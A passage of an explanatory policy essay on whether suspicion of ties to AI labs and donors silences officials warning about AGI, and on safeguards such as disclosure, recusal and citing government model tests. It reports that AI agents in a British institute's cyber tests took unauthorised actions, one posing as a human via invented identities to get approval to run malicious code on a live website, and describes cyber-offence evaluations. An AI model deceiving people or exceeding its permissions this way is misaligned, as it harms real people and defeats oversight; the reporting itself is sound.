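The members who did speak include Richard Blumenthal and Mike Rounds, whose offices both appeared in Politico's 2023 report on Horizon fellows. If exposure reliably silenced people, it would probably have silenced them first. The count can't show whether they would have said more without the report, or whether a less prominent member read it and decided to avoid the subject.

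Nobody seems to have published a year-by-year count of how often AGI or superintelligence came up in hearings between 2023 and 2026, but individual hearings suggest that members became bolder and that some were not very worried about ridicule. In June 2025, at a House hearing on competition with China, Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* to explain AGI, which he defined as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention", according to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress (2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats at the same hearing.

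A House roundtable in April 2026 "took a turn toward the existential" as members voiced their anxieties, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. On 3 September Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) described this as a first for a prominent American politician. By mid-October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, was calling for a similar ban.

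A proper count of officials' statements about AGI would have to allow for the growing number of hearings on AI. It would also have to distinguish between kinds of statement, because a search for "AGI" would count a demand to beat China the same way as a warning of extinction. Krishnamoorthi, for example, described China as making "an all-out push to dominate AGI".

### What voters thought in September 2026

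Elected officials have less reason to keep quiet if voters already share their worry. In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). These add up to the widely reported 63%. About 60% of Donald Trump's 2024 voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk. The London firm Public First ran the poll, surveying 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. It is not the American political group of the same name that Anthropic funds.

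Later polls found the same worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Opinion was more divided on the remedy. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing development and 31% wanted it to continue, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

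Forlini wrote that public feeling against AI seemed to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism, and cited the 63% figure. The poll can't support that claim because the pollsters were already halfway through their interviews when Trump called the warnings a hoax on 14 September. The interviews also took place within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, which may have temporarily raised the figure.

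Worry about AI also doesn't decide many votes. The pollster David Shor reported that AI ranked 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a week in which its importance had risen as much as in the whole previous year. So a politician could warn about AGI without offending most voters, but would gain few votes by it. A senator who fears the president's anger or a hostile super PAC may decide a warning isn't worth the risk.

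Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, guessed after the November elections that many more Republican senators were "quietly sympathetic" to action on AI. If he is right, some officials are keeping their views to themselves. But Wiblin wants Congress to act, and he doesn't name any of these senators. Loyalty to a president who opposes binding rules would also explain their silence at least as well as fear of looking captured.

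### Softening the message

An official who has softened a warning should sound franker in private than in public. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example of private frankness in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* He recalls a dinner where people concerned about AI talked about terrorists, and a serving elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe humanity out and might exist within three years.

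Soares does not name the official or say what he told the public, so the story doesn't show that he held back. The experts clearly did hold back. According to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, another account of the dinner, the boldest thing they could manage to say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. It adds that others have suggested a less flattering explanation, that such officials just tell an audience what it wants to hear.

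Campaign research gives politicians a reason to soften their words that is unrelated to suspicion. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The message that worked began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to the Hugging Face break-in and only then raised catastrophe. It would be hard to tell a politician who followed this advice from one who was afraid of being called a doomer.

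Matt Clifford warned effective altruists that talk of apocalypse seldom persuades policymakers, but he did so three months before Politico's article on the Taskforce, so he can't have been reacting to it. Britain later changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name, which could also be a softening of language, but a new government's different priorities are enough to explain it.

American politicians can also talk about powerful AI without sounding like effective altruists by framing it as a race with China. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) found that both parties liked this framing, though they used it to justify very different policies. *What Washington Says About AGI* names 21 members who take AGI seriously, and describes seven of them as worried mostly or only about losing that race. The count gives no evidence that any of the seven privately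 fear extinction, though some might, and rivalry with China is a serious concern in its own right.

Soares argues that softening the message backfires because people tend to sound wrong when they make arguments they don't really care about, and listeners notice. This applies especially to officials whom critics already suspect. If an official talks about bioweapons but worries mainly about extinction, she is concealing her main concern, and those critics can use that against her.

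### Avoiding experts with ties

Congress has shown little sign that suspicion makes officials avoid certain experts, which one would expect to see in withdrawn invitations, refused meetings, or witness lists that changed after an accusation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined the hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Companies took part even though the charge that they were trying to capture the rules was already common.

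After the July 2026 break-in and Coxon's resignation, lawmakers sought out the people the administration was denouncing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an Intelligencer report in which Soares describes a meeting with one representative that grew as others heard about it. About six members came through, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" such as how much time was left. Soares said he used to have to fight for lawmakers' attention. He has an obvious interest in describing his cause as popular, but his account is at least specific. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, had become worried about extinction after reading Soares's book.

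That autumn a Senate subcommittee on homeland security held a hearing on rogue AI. The witnesses included the president of METR, the head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of rapid progress. None of the five witnesses Mowshowitz lists spoke for a frontier lab, which may mean that senators had begun to prefer independent testers, though it is hard to compare one hearing about escaped AI agents with a series about AI in general. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, displayed a slide about Hugging Face.

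An observer quoted by Mowshowitz thought every senator present wanted both stricter liability for AI developers and new legislation. One senator asked whether Congress should make recursive self-improvement illegal. The observer, who was delighted by the hearing, added that the senators did not necessarily go as far as discussing existential risk. They may have been careful about the phrase, or thought a loss of control short of extinction was bad enough.

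This evidence comes from legislators, who answer to their own voters. Civil servants and army officers have much more to lose from meeting Soares if their political superiors have called effective altruism an enemy, and they can decline without anyone noticing.

### Being replaced

An official's replacement is easier to document than an official's silence, because someone loses a job. Attributing a replacement to suspicion would require evidence, from a document or a well-placed witness, that the official's ties or warnings were the reason. The closest case is Collin Burns, who was removed from CAISI, reportedly over his work for Anthropic rather than anything he had said about AGI. CAISI also reportedly stopped issuing public reports for a time, but nobody has shown that distrust of its staff was the reason. Paul Christiano, whose beliefs had reportedly provoked threats of resignation, kept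 his government post under two presidents.

One well-known removal could still deter others. A lab researcher who saw Burns lose the post within days might well turn down a government job. Showing this would require candidates willing to say they had refused for that reason. The centre still had no permanent director in November 2026, which is consistent with deterrence, but low pay and slow appointments would explain the vacancy equally well.

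### A risk report from a hostile administration

Trump's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a risk report at its first meeting, which is the most surprising evidence that officials are not generally staying silent. According to Hashim and Irwin, the report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The break-in had given the administration a reason to ask about these dangers that was unrelated to any donor.

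Emil Michael, whom the force asked to set up incident reporting, may find it easier than most officials to report something alarming. He has attacked the ideology behind AI safety, so nobody could plausibly accuse him of working for Open Philanthropy's successor.

A less obvious effect of the suspicion could be that officials who have worked with the movement, including many of the people who know how to test models, can't discuss AGI, while those who have attacked it still can. Nothing yet shows that this has happened. It would help to know whether career specialists with links to labs or donors contribute to the report, and whether the administration publishes it.

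### Why the effect is hard to measure

It is hard to tell whether this suspicion keeps officials from speaking about AGI, because silence leaves no record and can have other causes. An official may think the idea is nonsense, fear that colleagues will laugh, follow her party's line or know too little to comment. Campaigners add to the difficulty by recording only what people say. For example, If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* lists politicians who have spoken about superintelligence.

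People who have left a job can speak more freely, but comparing them with those still in it can mislead. Soares lists praise for his book from several former national security officials and none still in office. Fear may not explain the difference, because American ethics rules generally forbid serving executive officials to use their posts to endorse a product. Similarly, Mowshowitz writes that interviews about existential risk come mostly from former lab employees, because the labs' culture, and sometimes their rules, discourages current staff from talking.

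Suspicion could discourage officials from talking about AGI even if they talk about it more than before. Suppose critics accuse ten congressional offices of serving donors, and together those offices go from 10 public mentions of AGI in the year before to 15 in the year after. Ten similar offices that nobody accused go from 10 to 25. The accusations may have prevented ten mentions. This comparison works only if the two groups were alike to begin with, but critics tend to accuse the offices that talk about AGI most.

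Asking officials directly is more promising, if they can answer without exposing themselves. In a list experiment, researchers give half of a group of congressional staff four ordinary reasons for avoiding a subject and ask only how many apply. The other half get the same four plus a fifth, the fear of seeming to serve AI companies or donors. If the first group averages 1.6 reasons and the second 1.9, about 30% of staff share that fear, though no individual has admitted to it. With 200 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Researchers could then tell that some staff were holding back, but the share could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

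## How officials separate their warnings from labs and funders

An official who warns about AGI can publish her ties to labs and donors, give some of them up, and base her warning on evidence that doesn't come from the people she is tied to. These steps can't stop critics from looking for ties, and the most helpful one depends on what the critics accuse her of.

### Naming who pays

Disclosure is the easiest method. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from" when Politico asked him about the Horizon fellows for *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He compared the fellowship to a foundation that paid for foreign policy experts in Congress on behalf of a pro-Israel lobby group. The Senate's disclosure rule would reveal such a foundation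 but not the lobby group behind it, so a useful disclosure also has to name the payer's funders.

Disclosure should also cover what a fellow does. Richard Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether his Horizon fellow was helping with his plan to license AI companies. Todd Young's spokesperson said that his fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and was working mainly on biotechnology. Young's answer may have been incomplete, but it gave reporters a claim to check. Officials can also disclose who funded the studies they cite. One sentence is enough for a RAND study, because RAND publishes a list of its donors.

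Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico that the donors' influence was "all kind of hidden", and disclosure through a published list would have answered that complaint. It would not have satisfied Tim Stretton, who thinks congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. Under his rule, a donor worried about AI could pay for a fellow who worked on farming but not for one who worked on AI, which would end most of what Horizon does.

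Naming a funder may make a warning less persuasive, just as some doctors found drug trials less convincing when told that a company had funded them. Officials are still usually better off disclosing the tie themselves, because if a reporter uncovers it, they seem to have been hiding it. Jeff Alstott's Senate testimony did not mention Open Philanthropy's gift to RAND, and Politico reported the gift a month later.

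### Selling shares and staying out of decisions

Conflict-of-interest law goes further and requires officials to give up either the financial interest or their role in the decision. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their own finances. The same rule applies if the matter affects the finances of a spouse, minor child or business partner, an organisation the official serves as a director or employee, or anyone with whom the official is negotiating a job.

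Paul Christiano's promise to stay out of matters related to OpenAI is probably a legal duty as well as a courtesy, because he sits on the board of the non-profit that controls the company and the law treats the non-profit's financial interests as his own. The same law would have applied to Ben Buchanan if he had negotiated for a job with Anthropic while he was in the White House. It does not cover officials who only hope for a job offer from a lab.

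An official can still take part if the person who appointed him decides in writing, beforehand, that the financial interest is too small to affect his work. Anyone can request a copy of that waiver, though the agency may withhold parts of it. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, part of a database of federal enforcement records, lists two for fiscal year 2026. This may mean that ethics lawyers catch most problems early, or that prosecutors seldom look for violations.

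A second American rule deals with appearances. The Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) covers this rule, under which officials should stay out of a matter if a person or organisation they have close ties to is a party to it and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. The two rules treat common ties in AI policy very differently.

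| Tie | Criminal statute | Impartiality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Official or spouse owns shares in a lab | Official stays out of particular matters that affect the shares, unless a waiver or exemption applies | Adds little |
| Official is negotiating a job with a lab | Official stays out of particular matters that affect the lab's finances | A separate rule on job-seeking applies |
| Official left a lab less than a year ago | No effect if no financial tie remains | Official stays out of matters in which the lab is a party, unless the agency authorises otherwise |
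| Official's close friend works at a lab | No effect | Official should raise it if others would have reason to doubt her |
| Official donates to an effective altruist group | No effect | No effect from the donation alone |
| Official believes AGI is dangerous | No effect | No effect, as the rule itself makes clear |

Had Collin Burns not been removed from CAISI, the impartiality rule would have kept him out of tests of Anthropic's models for a year after he left the company, because Anthropic would have been a named party. The Commerce Department could still have authorised him to take part if it decided that the government's need for him outweighed doubts about his impartiality. In deciding, it could have weighed how sensitive the matter was and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. Burns had reportedly already given up his Anthropic equity, which would have dealt with the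 criminal statute.

The impartiality rule covers only matters with specific parties, which leaves a large gap for anyone worried about capture. In one of its examples, a Labor Department employee may help draft safety legislation even though it would cost her husband's employer money. CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties* confirms that general rulemaking falls outside the rule too. So a former Anthropic employee could help write a regulation for all frontier labs in his first month in government, even if only a handful of companies would have to follow it. If he still owned shares, he might have to stay out of that work, because the criminal statute isn't limited to matters with specific parties.

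Little in either rule concerns speech. The statute applies to decisions, advice and investigations in matters such as contracts, claims and applications, and a podcast interview predicting AGI does not easily fit that list. Britain dealt with this problem in Ian Hogarth's case by fixing the sale price of his shares.

Both rules cover financial interests better than friendships because financial interests leave records and an official can give them up. The Office of Government Ethics gives the example of a Defense Department official who leads the testing of a jet engine made by a division that his lifelong best friend runs. The rule does not list friendship among its relationships, but the official can raise it himself and step aside. This relies on him to disclose the friendship, since there is no official record of it.

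The rule deliberately exempts beliefs, with a note at the end that nothing in it suggests employees should avoid a matter because of their "political, religious, or moral views". This is sensible, because an official who had to avoid every matter on which she held a moral view could do little of her job. But it also means that recusal will not satisfy critics who object to effective altruists in government because of what they believe.

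Britain relies more on published conditions for each person. ACOBA's letter to Rishi Sunak left compliance to his "personal responsibility" and set no penalty. But it defined lobbying broadly, covering any communication with ministers, civil servants or special advisers meant to influence a decision, "wherever it takes place". It also gave the public the reasons for each condition. Most American officials don't have to put a recusal in writing, so outsiders often can't tell whether one exists.

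When officials recuse themselves, the government loses some of the expertise it hired them for, as happened with Christiano. Recusal is sometimes impractical because the conflict of interest covers too much of the work, as Matt Clifford found when he tried to chair a research agency while working for one of its suppliers.

### Experts on the public payroll

Much of the suspicion arises because governments borrow their experts. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, told Politico that ideally every relevant office would have "permanent in-house staff" who understood new technologies, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. He hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

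A publicly funded fellowship would be a modest start. Offices would still get a specialist for a year or two, but taxpayers would pay instead of a donor. Horizon's largest group had 35 fellows, and paying that many the $105,000 base salary it has offered would cost about $3.7 million a year before benefits and training. That is trivial for the federal government, though more than a third of what Congress gives CAISI.

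Congress once had a permanent body of this kind, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it set up in 1972 to write technical studies for its committees. The office's board had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so reviving it would mainly require money. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, without success. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has meanwhile built up its own technology team.

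A revived office would give senators advice independent of labs and donors. It would probably be slow, since the old office's studies often took more than a year, and a study of an AI model could come out after the company had replaced the model. It would also depend on legislators for its budget, and the original office lost its funding after control of Congress changed.

Britain has tried employing its own experts on a larger scale. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt said of frontier AI that there was "no one in the government who could get it right", and Hogarth quoted the remark in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report to reject it. The AI Security Institute now has enough technical staff that British ministers no longer need a donor-funded fellow or a lab's lobbyist to explain a model to them. Many of those staff learned their trade at the labs, however, and a public salary doesn't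 change where they formed their views.

### Citing a test that the government ran

On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, two British ministers wrote to business leaders about the danger of cyberattacks. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) relied on the AI Security Institute rather than asking readers to believe Anthropic. The institute had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before.

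The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into target systems and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control, which the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

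The institute also said that its testers had helped the model by telling it to attack and giving it access to the network. OpenAI had left this sort of detail out of its account of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker. The institute added that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

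Kendall and Jarvis left out these limits. They also wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, which is too broad because the institute's estimate concerned hacking. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had put the doubling time at eight months, and only for the length of some cyber tasks. Ministers can still overstate the results of an independent test, but the test lets others catch the overstatement. The ministers' practical advice did match the evidence, since they told firms to fix basic weaknesses and the test had shown a danger to weakly defended networks.

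The faster estimate also rests on a short record. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* notes that the institute cut its estimated doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026, that the newest models then beat that trend, and that it was unclear whether this was a lasting change or a single jump. The length of tasks grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, but eightfold if it doubles every four.

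The institute showed its independence most convincingly when it published a report that embarrassed both the labs and itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions during its own cyber tests. One invented online identities to pose as a human and get approval to run malicious code on a live website. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly". The institute was blunter, describing "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations".

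Officials are also harder to accuse of fearmongering when they cite improvements alongside alarming results. They could cite, for example, the institute's December 2025 report on trends, which found that its testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation.

### What the testers need from the companies

The institute can test only the models that companies voluntarily give it. The American government can also restrict its access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that in June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. In September, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from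 the institute until American authorities had reviewed them.

Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only certain American organisations could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" still allowed it to test many leading models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. For example, it had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

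Access had improved by October, when Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

Companies also have models that no outsider has seen. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump, estimates that in early 2026 the top companies' models of this kind were about two months ahead of the public ones. So an official who cites a government test should say which model the testers examined and, if she knows, which ones they could not access.

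American officials have less to cite. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

### Using several sources and publishing the dissent

An official can also look for evidence from people who don't share a funder or an employer. Suppose three research groups each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a danger. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in about one case in 1,000. If they all rely on the same lab briefing, and the briefing is wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong in one case in ten.

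The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the broadest attempt to pool such evidence. More than 100 experts worked on it under Yoshua Bengio, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers. It reviews published research, describes where experts disagree and makes no policy recommendations. It has ties of its own, since Bengio's institute in Montreal has taken money from Google and the AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat. But no single lab or donor chose its writers, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of one network.

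In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the renamed institute, Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the first report's warning that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He added that "we do not yet know the full extent of these risks". Critics can disagree with him, but they can't fairly call the warning a company's sales pitch.

An official who quotes dissent weakens her warning somewhat, but it protects her if the danger turns out to be smaller than she feared. After the ministers' letter about Mythos, The Record reported that the security technologist Bruce Schneier and others thought early claims risked overstating the immediate threat, and that similar warnings had accompanied earlier AI tools. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the public evidence and set out the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5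 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

Epoch also shows how hard it is to find a source with no ties to labs or funders. Open Philanthropy has funded it, and OpenAI paid it to create a set of mathematics problems. Rejecting every source with such ties would exclude many of the people who measure AI systems professionally. A more practical standard is that an official's sources should not all have the same ties.

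Government testers need outside review as well. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that the AI Security Institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting. He told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### Backing what the lab or the donor opposes

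An official can weaken the suspicion that she serves a lab by supporting a measure the lab is fighting. Large technology companies lobbied against California's SB 1047, for example, so a legislator who backed the bill in 2024 had a strong answer to the charge of industry capture.

The same vote probably strengthened the charge of philanthropic capture, because an Open Philanthropy grantee had helped to draft the bill. To show independence from the donors, the legislator would have had to take a position the donors disliked, such as supporting looser limits on chip exports or more money for work on bias than on extinction. An official accused of capture by both industry and philanthropy may need a separate position to answer each charge.

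The labs also disagree with one another. A senator who supported licences in 2023 was siding with OpenAI's chief executive against a co-founder of Anthropic.

This safeguard can also distort policy if an official picks a measure because a lab opposes it. She should choose one she would defend regardless of the lab's position. Blumenthal's spokesperson told Politico that the senator "unsparingly prioritizes consumer interest over industry interests", a claim anyone can check against his votes.

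### Rewriting a warning

Suppose that in May 2026, after a briefing from an AI company, an American senator plans to tell a local business group:

> The people who build AI have told me that machines able to do almost any intellectual job are three years away, and that these systems will be able to break into any company in America. When the experts are this frightened, Congress has to act now.

The senator may be right, but the audience can't tell who the experts are, what they sell or whether anyone has checked their claims. With the safeguards, the speech might read:

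> An AI company told me in April that AI able to do most intellectual work as well as skilled people could be three years away. The company is raising money and gains if investors believe that, and I know of no independent test that could confirm the date. The Horizon Institute pays the fellow who helped me write this speech. Its main early funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has long worried about AI and has had ties to two AI companies. The evidence on hacking is better. Britain's AI Security Institute, which British taxpayers fund, told Anthropic's Mythos Preview to attack a simulated company network. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, so the test does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company, and some security experts think people are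 exaggerating the threat. I want independent testers to examine such models before release, with the power to delay it. The company that briefed me opposes this. I will ask Congress for stricter rules if the next models succeed against networks that people are defending, and I will tell you that I was too worried if they fail.

The main change is to the senator's claim, which now refers to a weakly defended network instead of "any company in America" because the test supports only that. The AGI forecast remains, but the audience now knows that it comes from an interested party and that the hacking test does not confirm it.

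The new version is more than four times as long, and an opponent could quote only the sentence about Horizon. On television, the senator might only have time to say that British government testers, not the companies, found that a new model could take over a poorly defended network. The funding and the caveats could go in a written version that reporters can find.

The senator also commits herself to following the evidence when she says what would change her mind. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulation yet, one of them in just over five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". But the simulated network again had no human defenders, so the senator could call the progress worrying and still lack the result she had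 asked for.

### Critics whom no rule will satisfy

These safeguards reassure people with a specific doubt. Someone who fears a tester owns shares in a lab can read that he has sold them, and someone who thinks a lab exaggerated its model's abilities can read the government's test results.

These measures don't persuade people who treat any association as proof. The Stanford Review counted having an EA Forum account as a link to a plot, and no ethics form could have removed that link. Disclosure may even give such critics more material, because they can treat every donor or former employer an official names as another connection.

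An official can ask a critic what evidence would show that she was acting independently. If the critic asks for a waiver, a list of funders or the full results of a test, the official should supply it if she can. If the critic can't name anything, more disclosure won't settle the argument, and the official would do better to spend her time on the evidence about AI.
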